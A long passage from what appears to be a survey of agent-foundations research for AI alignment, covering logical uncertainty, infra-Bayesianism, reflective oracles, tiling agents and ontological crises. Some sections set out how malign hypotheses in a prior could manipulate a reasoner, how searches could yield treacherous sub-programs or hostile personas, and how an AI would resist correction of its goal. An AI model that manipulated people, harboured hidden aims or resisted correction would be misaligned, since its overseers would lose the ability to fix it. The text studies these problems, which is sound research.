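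The guarantees have no useful deadlines, because no program can calculate, for every provable sentence, the day by which its price will be within a given margin of one dollar. Such a program would let us decide whether any sentence was provable, which no program can do for arithmetic. Prices of unprovable sentences settle below one dollar, so we could search for a proof while checking whether the price had missed a deadline. The algorithm is also very slow. Garrabrant and colleagues leave its running time unspecified, but it finds prices by brute force, and checking a set of prices for just 20 sentences can mean going through 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, combinations of true and false. They call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" and note that it doesn't choose what to reason about.

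*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty. It contrasts logical induction with programs that treat a statement only as proved or not proved within a time limit. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) takes another approach, estimating mathematical quantities from explicit but inconclusive arguments. It points out that a logical inductor instead gives more weight to algorithms that have predicted well so far. A good record may be enough for forecasting, but it doesn't explain why a particular statement is likely to be true.

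### Hypotheses that leave things open

Logical induction deals with an agent that can't work out what its hypotheses imply. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to handle a different problem, which is that the environment may not exactly match any hypothesis the agent can consider (AXRP podcast, 2021). An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each action by its lowest expected utility across the set.

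Suppose the controller knows only that the probability of frost is between 0.2 and 0.7. Fuel has also become expensive, so running the heater now gives a utility of 5 whatever the weather. With the heater off, the utility is still 10 on a mild night and 0 on a frosty one.

| Action | Frost probability 0.2 | Frost probability 0.7 | Worst case | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
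| Heater off | 8 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 |

A Bayesian agent that spreads its belief evenly over the range uses the average probability, 0.45, and leaves the heater off. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, which are 5 with the heater on and 3 with it off, and turns the heater on. If it later learns that the probability is at most 0.4, the worst case with the heater off rises to 6, so it leaves the heater off.

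The range allows the probability to change every night, possibly depending on everything that has happened, including what the controller did, so it isn't a guess about one fixed but unknown number. A hypothesis like this can be true even when the controller is far too small to model the weather. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. The robot can describe the movement of objects fairly well with fixed probabilities, but it can have at most a set of probabilities for the behaviour of people, who may also react to what it has done before.

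The method depends heavily on the choice of set. If the range ran from 0 to 1, the controller would heat the greenhouse on every night of the year. Appel and Kosoy's answer is that an agent can learn which constraints hold. They define its regret over $T$ rounds against a hypothesis $M$ as

$$\max_{\theta \text{ allowed by } M} \Big( T \cdot \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \Big),$$

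where $f^M(a)$ is the worst-case expected reward of action $a$ under $M$, $\theta$ is the way the environment actually behaves, and $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$. With the range in the table, the benchmark is 5 per night. But several hypotheses can be true at once. If the probability of frost in fact never goes above 0.3, the narrower hypothesis that says so is also true, and its benchmark is 7. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis it considers must come close to 7 on average, so it isn't stuck with its most pessimistic true hypothesis.

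Appel and Kosoy call a class of hypotheses learnable if some algorithm keeps regret over $T$ rounds below a multiple of $T^p$ for a fixed $p < 1$, so that regret per round shrinks to zero. Whether a class is learnable depends on its decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. In each round, a good agent should either earn a high reward or gain information that helps it tell its hypotheses apart. The coefficient measures the regret the agent still risks when it chooses the best mix of actions but can't tell its current forecast from the truth because they differ by at most a small error $\varepsilon$. In Appel and Kosoy's version, a hypothesis is close to the forecast if the forecast lies in or near the hypothesis's set.

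They prove that the class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$ and the agent can forecast accurately enough, but not if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every such power. The bounds on regret can be loose. When the coefficient shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, for instance, the regret could grow at any rate from $T^{1/2}$ to $T^{3/4}$, not counting the regret from forecasting.

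The forecasts come from a betting market, an idea Appel and Kosoy took partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that gains money when the hypothesis is true and the market's forecast is far from the hypothesis's set. Another bettor gains when the market forecasts more reward than arrives. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can therefore keep winning indefinitely, which limits the forecasting errors. With 1,000 hypotheses, the accumulated squared error stays below about 12 with 99% probability, however long the agent runs.

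Appel and Kosoy also improve two earlier bounds. In a version of reinforcement learning where an adversary has some control over what happens after each action, they reduce the upper bound on regret over $T$ episodes from order $T^{2/3}$ to order $T^{1/2}$. At a million episodes, ignoring the other factors, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000. In a simpler problem where the state doesn't change, their bound grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class instead of the square of that number. They don't address computing time, and it remains open whether a fast algorithm can achieve the $T^{1/2}$ rate in the first problem.

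Infra-Bayesianism may also help with the decision problems in the previous section. Diffractor and Vanessa write in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that it leads naturally to an implementation of updateless decision theory.

### Reasoners that model each other

An agent's world may contain other agents that are modelling it in turn. Game theorists say that an agent's prior has a grain of truth if it gives some weight to how the other players actually behave. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that in repeated games, Bayesian players whose priors all have a grain of truth end up close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them could gain much by changing strategy alone.

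Such priors are hard to construct. Meulemans and colleagues describe a case with two players in which the first player's best strategy is missing from the second player's list. Adding it changes the second player's beliefs and therefore its best strategy, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Adding that strategy changes the first player's best strategy again. A solution needs a class of hypotheses that already contains the best strategies of agents who use that class. Ordinary programs can't achieve this by simulating each other, because each simulation would contain another, without end.

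Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid the infinite loop. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, gives a precise definition. A question names a program $T$, a history $\sigma$ and a threshold $p$, and in effect asks whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. For every $T$ and $\sigma$ there must be a number $q$ with

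$$\Pr(T \text{ outputs } 1 \mid \sigma) \;\le\; q \;\le\; 1 - \Pr(T \text{ outputs } 0 \mid \sigma),$$

such that the oracle answers yes if $p < q$ and no if $p > q$. If $p = q$, it may answer at random. When $T$ is certain to finish, $q$ is just the probability that it outputs 1. Otherwise $q$ also settles how to share out the probability that $T$ never finishes.

The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability $q$. It asks the oracle whether $q$ is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If $q$ were above 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0, so $q$ would have to be 0. If $q$ were below 1/2, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1, so $q$ would have to be 1. The only consistent value is 1/2, where the oracle can answer yes half the time, and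 the program then outputs 1 half the time.

Reflective oracles exist, though no program can compute one exactly. A program can compute a sequence of guesses that converges to the answers of some reflective oracle, but in general it can't determine when a guess has become accurate. With such an oracle, a version of AIXI can consider worlds that contain other agents of its own kind, which solves the grain-of-truth problem for agents that stand outside their worlds. However, Demski and Garrabrant point out that these agents still have unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs, so they have no logical uncertainty.

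Kusum shows that the oracle also helps with hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Ordinary Solomonoff induction, which predicts using AIXI's simplicity prior but takes no actions, can fail to learn a rule as simple as "every second bit repeats the bit before it" when the other bits are chosen to mislead it. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane built such a sequence by using the predictor's own forecasts to choose the other bits. The rule always holds, but the predictor's probability for the correct bit keeps falling short of 1 by at least a fixed amount.

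The reflective version learns the rule. Kusum's proof constructs a rival predictor that follows the rule where it applies and copies the reflective predictor everywhere else. Because the oracle can answer questions about the reflective predictor, this rival is one of the hypotheses in the prior. The guarantee about bits therefore limits how much the rival can outperform the reflective predictor.

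The same argument covers ranges of probabilities like the one in the greenhouse example. If two computable functions give lower and upper limits for the probability that the next bit is 1, and $d_t$ is the distance from the forecast at step $t$ to that range, then

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t d_t^2\Big] \le (K + C)\ln 2,$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the limits and $C$ is a constant. If $K + C$ is 100 bits, the forecast misses the range by more than 0.1 on at most about 3,500 nights in expectation, however long the record. This holds for every process that respects the limits, including one that no program could model. Kusum's predictor doesn't choose actions, so an agent that used it would still need a decision rule.

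### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues study how self-predicting agents interact. They first assume that each agent's beliefs about whole universes have a grain of truth, and prove that the agents' behaviour then converges to a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent does nearly the best it can given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Under further conditions, those beliefs come to match the real correlations.

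The second half of the paper constructs a prior that satisfies this assumption. It proves that there is a reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. The inductor's hypotheses include all computable universes, and it is an alternative to reflective oracles. Like AIXI, it is an ideal rather than a program to run, but Meulemans and colleagues connect it to present-day AI because foundation models also predict actions and observations together.

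These agents reason evidentially because of how they represent themselves. AIXI treats its action as an input from outside the world, so the action gives it no evidence about which world it is in. An agent with a single prior over universes that include it learns something about the universe from its own action. Suppose two agents play a game in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. If an agent thinks the other will make the same choice as it does with probability $r$, its expected payoff is $3r$ from cooperating and $5 - 4r$ from defecting, so it cooperates when $r$ is above 5/7.

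A simplicity prior favors such correlations because a program that describes two similar agents can reuse most of its code, which makes it shorter than one that describes two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under their prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. They argue from this that evidential reasoning is rational for embedded agents. But the termite letter also relies on correlation, and a prior over universes doesn't by itself distinguish correlations an agent should act on from those it should ignore.

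### Manipulation from inside the prior

So far the worry has been that a prior leaves out the true world. A prior that includes everything computable has another problem, which Christiano described in 2016. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and some of those universes may run long enough to contain intelligent beings. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The beings work out that reasoners in other universes make important decisions using a simplicity prior.
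2. They choose a conspicuous place in their own universe, one that a short program could pick out and read as output.
3. There they write the observations that one of these reasoners has made so far, followed by false predictions that would lead it to act as they wish.
4. The program "simulate this universe and read that place" now fits all of the reasoner's data, so it remains in the prior with a weight that depends only on its length.

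The honest hypothesis also has to describe a universe and then specify which part of it produces the reasoner's data, such as a particular camera. This specification is sometimes called a bridge rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the laws of either universe take 300 bits, and that locating the camera takes 200 more but locating the conspicuous place takes only 50. The beings have to divide their efforts among many possible targets, but they can concentrate on reasoners whose decisions matter. If there are 2<sup>100</sup> of these, the division adds the equivalent of 100 bits. The manipulated hypothesis then takes 450 bits and the honest one takes 500, so the manipulated hypothesis has 2<sup>50</sup> times the weight.

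The guarantee about bits does not prevent this, because a reasoner that gives the truth a probability of only 1% at one critical moment loses less than 7 bits, and the beings can predict perfectly the rest of the time. Demski and Garrabrant warn more generally that a search over any space rich enough to contain agents may find agents with goals of their own, which will have an incentive to look aligned.

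Nobody can calculate the hypotheses' real lengths, so the honest one may be shorter. The beings would also have to discover which reasoners exist and which universal machine each one uses to measure simplicity. Rival groups in different universes might want incompatible things, which would divide their influence. These objections make the attack less certain, but they don't show that its weight is small.

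Others would change the prior to penalize running time, which counts against programs that simulate a universe whose inhabitants then compute somebody else's observations. But an exact simulation of our own universe is also very slow, so the penalty counts against that hypothesis as well. A practical reasoner would use quick approximations instead, and one of them could be an agent that makes good predictions for its own reasons.

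Another proposal has the AI ask a person for help whenever its leading hypotheses disagree about something important. This can protect the AI from a manipulated hypothesis, which has to disagree with the correct one at some point to have any effect. The protection works only if the correct hypothesis has enough weight to be among the leaders and the person can answer before the AI has to decide.

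Kosoy's theory would remove part of the advantage that malign hypotheses have over the honest one. Its hypotheses describe the universe without giving the agent's inputs a special place, so the honest hypothesis no longer needs bits to specify the location of the agent's camera. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) covers the theory along with bridge rules and malign priors.

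### What a formal goal inherits

A purely mathematical goal about live seedlings has to say which seedlings. Among all the worlds that mathematics can describe, some have thriving greenhouses and some have none, and the goal has to pick out ours. The usual way is to weight possible worlds by simplicity and by how well they fit some data that the goal's author supplies. The value of an action $a$ is then

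$$\sum_q w(q)\, u(q, a),$$

where $w(q)$ is the weight of world $q$ and $u(q, a)$ is how well things go there if the AI does $a$. "The actual world" in such a goal means whatever $w$ favours, so any defect in the prior becomes a defect in the goal.

Suppose 0.4 of the weight is on our world and 0.6 is on a program whose inhabitants have copied the author's data. They will keep their simulated seedlings alive only if the AI obeys them. Tending the real greenhouse scores 10 in our world and 0 in theirs, for a weighted total of 4. Obeying them scores 1 in our world and 9 in theirs, for a weighted total of 5.8, so an AI that maximises this goal obeys.

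If our world isn't among the worlds $q$, the sum contains no term for the real seedlings, and the AI has no reason to care what happens to them. Replacing the average with a worst case, as infra-Bayesianism does, would change the goal, so its author would have to specify that too. The sum is also far too large to evaluate, so the AI has to estimate it. This is a problem of logical uncertainty, and logical induction gives no computable bound on how long such an estimate will take to become accurate.

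Mistakes in a goal are also harder to correct than mistakes in a forecast. An ordinary reasoner drops a manipulated hypothesis as soon as one of its predictions fails, but the weights in a written goal stay fixed. The AI has no reason to change them, because doing so wouldn't help it achieve its current goal. The author could let the weights update on later observations, but the formula would then have to define mathematically which events count as observations.

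## How an agent can trust its successors and its own parts

An AI that doesn't change its goal may still rewrite the rest of its code or build a new system to do its work. A successor is a later version of an agent, or a new agent that it builds. An agent usually builds a successor to find better actions than it can find itself, so it can't approve the successor by checking every action in advance. Similarly, a weak chess player can't predict a champion's moves but can predict that the champion will almost certainly win. Researchers call reasoning about such a successor Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked on how hard it is to write characters more intelligent than their author.

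*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if it would prefer not to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so that they repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. Causal decision theory does not tile, because a causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem would rather become an agent that takes one box. The same definition of trust applies to people deciding whether to rely on an AI, and to an AI deciding whether to let people modify it, which is central to corrigibility.

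### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, studied agents that act only on proofs. Suppose the greenhouse controller takes an action $b$ only if it has proved, in a formal system $T$, that $b$ leads to its goal $G$, the survival of the seedlings. It could build a faster controller that follows the same rule and also uses $T$. It then reasons as follows:

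1. The new controller's code shows that it will take an action $b$ only if $T$ proves $b \rightarrow G$.
2. The old controller can't foresee which actions those will be, so it needs a general reason to think they will all lead to $G$.
3. The reason it needs is that whatever $T$ proves about such actions is true, or $\Box(b \rightarrow G) \rightarrow (b \rightarrow G)$ for every $b$.
4. The old controller does its own reasoning in $T$, so $T$ has to prove this statement. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove it for a given $b$ only if $T$ already proves $b \rightarrow G$.

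The old controller could therefore approve the new one only if $T$ proved the safety of every action the new one might take. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle, and it means the old controller would have to find the proofs that the new one was meant to find.

Adding the missing statement to $T$ as an axiom doesn't help. If the axiom covers the enlarged system itself, Löb's theorem implies that this system proves every action safe, including draining the fuel tank. If it covers only the old $T$, the controller can trust $T$ but not the enlarged system it now uses.

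The controller could instead approve any successor that acts only on proofs in $T$, without checking whether what $T$ proves is true. But it would then judge successors by whether a proof exists instead of whether the seedlings survive, and no later version could adopt a better formal system.

### Partial solutions and their costs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present several ways around the obstacle. The simplest uses a sequence of systems, in which $T_0$ is ordinary arithmetic and each $T_{n+1}$ adds to $T_n$ the axiom that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that reasons in $T_{100}$ can approve a successor that reasons in $T_{99}$, and so on down. After 100 generations the agents reach $T_0$ and can approve no more successors. Each successor also has a weaker logic than the agent that built it, which is odd if the agents are supposed to be improving themselves.

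Another construction gives a chain of systems with no last member. Let $\psi(n)$ be the statement that the $n$th possible proof does not derive a contradiction from standard set theory. The $n$th system, $T_n$, consists of arithmetic plus the axiom that if $\psi(n)$ holds, then whatever $T_{n+1}$ proves is true. An agent using $T_n$ can check $\psi(n)$ directly and, if it holds, trust a successor that uses $T_{n+1}$. That successor can trust one that uses $T_{n+2}$ in the same way, and so on without end.

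The drawback is that every system in the chain also proves that $\psi$ fails somewhere, and therefore that set theory is inconsistent. If set theory is in fact consistent, the systems are still reliable when they prove that something never happens, such as the greenhouse freezing, but not when they prove that something eventually happens. Suppose an agent has to repair a fuel leak at some point. It can prove that its successor will repair the leak, so it builds the successor and leaves the leak alone. If every successor does the same, the leak is never repaired.

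A third approach uses one system for every generation but adds a whole number $\kappa$ whose value the system never specifies. Its new axiom is that if $\kappa$ is above zero, whatever the system proves about $\kappa$ is true of $\kappa - 1$. Suppose the controller acts only on proofs that the seedlings will survive the next $\kappa$ nights. Its successor will take over tomorrow and act only on proofs that they will survive $\kappa$ nights from then. The controller can conclude that they will survive $\kappa - 1$ nights from then, and adding tonight gives $\kappa$ nights in total. It can therefore approve the successor, which can approve its own successor in the same way. However, the guarantee covers only some unspecified finite number of nights.

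*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent prove theorems but never act. The first agent then only has to decide whether to rely on the second's report that a proof exists. The paper gives a method for deciding this, which is easier than approving unseen actions in advance. For a machine that rewrites itself, the restriction might mean limiting which parts of its code it can change. But the first agent must then take every action itself, so it can't delegate a job that requires faster reactions than its own.

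### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles. Some researchers have moved toward probabilistic approaches. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to work on tiling, has lost interest in the proof-based approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious.

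Demski and colleagues sketch such results for updateless agents. In their model, a policy assigns an action to every observation, and any memory counts as part of the observation. Some actions are self-modifying, which means they always succeed in making the agent respond to certain observations in certain ways. Each self-modifying action has an imitation that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot might pretend to use a soldering iron on its own circuits.

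All their theorems assume some form of fairness, because otherwise an agent could do worse just for not modifying itself. The first such assumption is that a policy's value depends only on outward behaviour. Tiling then follows immediately for an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. Any policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that behaves identically without it and is worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in advance in one enormous calculation and has no later decisions to trust.

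Dai's original version of updateless decision theory is more realistic in this respect. It chooses a response to one observation at a time, though it still judges that response by its prior. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press but tells it which turn it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If the agent believes that it presses red on the other turn with probability $r$, red is worth $5r$ and green is worth $10(1-r)$. It presses red whenever $r$ is above 2/3, and would do better to rewrite itself to press green both times.

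The main theorem excludes such traps. It shows that this kind of agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, under five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the response to just one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- Modifying itself is worth exactly as much to the agent as performing the imitation while already being disposed to give the new response.
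- Leaving a later response to whatever its calculations pick out as best is worth at least as much as the best response it could name now.
- The later response that looks best by itself also looks best in combination with the best present action.
- The agent knows its own decision rule, but not necessarily which actions the rule will select.

Suppose the controller considers rewiring itself at dusk so that it will run the heater if the thermometer reads −2 °C at midnight. Write $a_m$ for the rewiring, $\hat{a}_m$ for its imitation and $\bar{a}$ for running the heater at that reading. Let $a$ range over actions at dusk that aren't self-modifying, and $a'$ over responses at midnight. With $u$ for utility, the proof runs:

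$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[u \mid a_m] &= \mathbb{E}[u \mid \hat{a}_m, \bar{a}] \\
&\le \max_{a,\,a'} \mathbb{E}[u \mid a, a'] \\
&\le \max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a,\ \text{best response at midnight}] \\
&= \max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a]
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses fairness. The second holds because no particular pair of actions can be worth more than the best pair. The third uses the assumption about leaving later responses open, and the last uses the remaining assumptions about coordination and the decision rule. So the controller does at least as well by choosing an ordinary action now and waiting until midnight to make the midnight decision. The result allows ties, so it doesn't show that the agent will refuse a modification it considers equally good.

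Much of the argument depends on the third assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and concede that this comes close to requiring the agent to foresee its choice. They expect that the limit on self-modification can be relaxed, but probably not removed. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

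They want to replace these assumptions with a realistic account of limited computing power, starting from logical induction. Updatelessness causes trouble here because a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, and an updateless agent would base its decisions on them. They propose that the agent use later information wherever this is advantageous. In a version of counterfactual mugging with stakes of $10 and $100, Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and refuse to pay if the chance of being asked exceeds 10/11. If Omega averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Nobody has yet worked out how to apply this to information that an agent gains by thinking, where it isn't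 clear what counts as an observation.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the third assumption. If the assumption holds only to within an error of $\varepsilon$, the agent can prefer a self-modification by at most $\varepsilon$, because the other steps of the proof don't amplify the error. For a suitable learning agent, the average error shrinks to zero over time. Occasional large errors are still possible, though, and one bad self-modification might be permanent.

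The result also requires the agent to treat its responses to different observations as independent, unless other conditions replace this one. Suppose one action is worth 0.9 or 0.2 depending on a later response, and another is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first action is better whichever response follows. But if the agent is sure that the first action goes with the worse response and the second with the better one, it values them at 0.2 and 0.8 and picks the second. The same kind of misleading correlation makes an evidential agent pay the sender of the termite letter.

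Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the separate class of self-modifying actions. Instead, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. This suits an embedded agent better, because even an ordinary action like switching on a heater might cause a voltage drop that corrupts the controller's memory. The change also removes the assumption that a self-modification always works as intended. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement on *Understanding Trust*.

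### Sub-programs with their own aims

An agent also has to trust its own components, a problem that Demski and Garrabrant call subsystem alignment. The problem arises whenever an agent searches for a program to do some task and then runs what it finds, because the program may have harmful aims. Some hypotheses in a simplicity prior may have such aims too. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski adds that the rarity of harmful programs offers little protection, because a powerful search discards nearly everything except the programs that score very well, and some of the harmful ones will be among them.

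Demski proposes defining such programs mathematically and then proving that a search is very unlikely to return one. A definition could treat harmful behaviour after training as an ordinary failure to generalize. A strong enough guarantee against such failures would rule out that behaviour, but a guarantee that errors are rare would not, since one well-timed error can be enough to cause harm. The definition could therefore weight errors by their importance. Other definitions could be based on an explicit representation of goals inside the program, or on elaborate computation while it runs, though it isn't clear that excluding programs with these features would exclude all the dangerous ones.

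Having the search favour short programs may not be enough to rule out harmful ones. A program that only predicts the weather doesn't need goals or plans, so it should be shorter than one that has them. But if a task involves predicting people, even an honest program has to represent goals and planning, and a harmful program can reuse that code. It may also be possible to make almost any program treacherous by adding a short piece of code. Nobody knows how to prove that the harmful version must be much longer.

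Favouring fast or small programs does not clearly help either. The simplest way to avoid elaborate computation is a table that lists the right output for every input, but with 30 on/off sensors the table would need more than a billion entries, and a sophisticated algorithm could be far smaller. We could penalize computing time more heavily, but a human brain uses roughly the same amount of processing for each output, so any limit generous enough for a long-running task also allows humanlike intelligence. A program that needs a long calculation before it acts against its users can spread it over months of normal work. Some researchers think time limits make the problem worse, because a program with little time gains more from managing it deliberately.

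### Agents made of agents

These arguments treat a harmful part as an intruder. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when several agents can form a larger one that benefits them all. They represent an agent as a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, which stands for both what it predicts and what it favours. The utility of an outcome $o$ is $\log P_i(o)$, a choice they take from the way developers train language models. The combined agent uses a logarithmic pool,

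$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i},$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1 and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In many neural networks, adding up the raw scores of several components just before the final step has this effect. A part benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution.

With only two outcomes, pooling two agents that differ cannot make one better off without making the other worse off, because the pooled probability always lies between their own. If the agents give outcome A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, a pool with equal weights gives it about 0.79. Both agents favour A, so the agent that gave it 0.6 gains and the agent that gave it 0.9 loses. If the agents favour different outcomes, both lose.

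With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. Suppose a controller has one part for heating and one for watering:

| Outcome | Heating part | Watering part | Pool with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and moist | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Warm and dry | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Cool and moist | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Each part nearly rules out the other's second choice, so pooling moves probability to the outcome they both like best. Using natural logarithms, pooling raises each part's expected utility from −0.55 to −0.53, whereas a simple average of the two distributions would lower it to −0.84. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit one part without harming another, however many outcomes there are. They compare averaging to choosing a dictator at random.

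They also prove that for some collections of agents, no positive weights let every agent gain. They show that a language model's friendly persona can bring a hostile counterpart with it. For small changes, drawing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than reinforcing the friendly one alone.

The results depend on treating predictions as preferences. A part that predicts frost with 90% confidence counts as wanting frost, which is natural for a program that generates text but strange for a weather forecaster. Utility in this sense also tends to rise when the pool becomes more certain of an outcome that a part already favours, whether or not that outcome is good, and both parts in the example could just as easily have agreed on killing the seedlings.

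### Preserving a bad goal

A formal goal needs some theory of this kind because an AI that pursues the goal might otherwise build a successor that doesn't. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stephen Omohundro argued early on that agents will tend to keep their goals, because an agent judges a proposed change to its utility function by the function it has now. For example, if the greenhouse controller switched to a goal of only saving fuel, it would leave the heater off on nights when its present goal favours running it. The controller therefore rejects the switch.

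*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves a version of this and shows that the goal doesn't need a penalty for self-modification. A penalty could discourage useful changes, such as those that make the agent faster without altering what it does, and it may be hard to write one that exempts only those. The proof assumes that the agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), many learning systems don't meet the conditions for the argument, including those that learn which actions lead to reward without modelling the world.

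None of these results depends on the goal being a good one, and the proof in *Understanding Trust* works for any $u$. If the controller's goal had mistakenly specified a certain voltage on a sensor instead of live seedlings, the controller would protect the voltage just as carefully. It would also have the same reason to resist correction of the goal as to resist sabotage, since either would lead to lower voltages. Better methods for making a goal survive self-improvement therefore make it more important to get the goal right before the AI starts pursuing it.

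## Making a goal refer to things in the world

An AI can keep its goal exactly as written and still lose track of what the goal refers to. A goal that mentions seedlings or carbon atoms depends on the AI's ontology, which a capable AI will revise as it learns.

### The diamond-maximiser

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explores this problem with an imaginary AI whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks easy to define because each carbon atom in a diamond bonds to four others, so the AI would only have to count such atoms. To set other difficulties aside, the entry assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power, faces no similar agents and stands outside its world, as AIXI does. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* notes that adding other agents would bring back Newcomb-like problems and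 logical uncertainty.

AIXI itself can't have this goal. Its hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and we know how to interpret only their output, the predicted percepts. A program might contain a model of every atom in the world, but no general rule would find the diamonds in it.

A designer could instead allow only hypotheses that simulate worlds made of classical atoms. Suppose every carbon atom in these simulations has the label 6 and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The goal is then to maximise the number of atoms labelled 6 whose lists contain exactly four other atoms labelled 6.

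In our universe, however, atoms have parts and obey quantum mechanics, and none of this AI's hypotheses describes that directly. The simplest hypothesis that fits its observations is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the AI's camera. The AI will therefore try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer. It has no reason to make any here, because under this hypothesis our diamonds are only data in the simulation. An AI that believed in quarks but gave every world made of them the same utility would act the same way.

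The common-sense response is to redefine a carbon atom as one with six protons in its nucleus and keep pursuing the goal. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports no known formula for it. Rebinding can also involve value judgements. An AI that has discovered neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. Arbital compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, whose minds have some but not all of the parts of a human mind.

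The problem will probably arise before any new physics is discovered. An AI with limited computing power would represent an aeroplane in terms of wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. It would change these representations whenever it found more efficient ones.

### Ontological crises

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) proposed a way to translate a utility function from an old model to a new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. A table $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action $x$, and a table $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

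The method looks for two mappings. The first, $\phi$, turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and the second, $\psi$, goes the other way. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility of its old counterparts. With small corrections to the notation, the best mappings are those that minimise

$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi),$$

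where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. To calculate the first term, we translate a new state into the old model, work out there what the action does, translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction. The last two terms check that both models expect the same sensor readings.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right but can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The first three columns below show the results of the best mapping from ten runs of a simple search. The last column shows the results of the same mapping for a different goal, standing in the second place from the left.

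| Place in the new model | Counterpart in the old model | Utility, goal at the right end | Utility, goal at the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as one would hope. But with the other goal, the middle place gets half the utility of the second place, though nobody chose that ratio.

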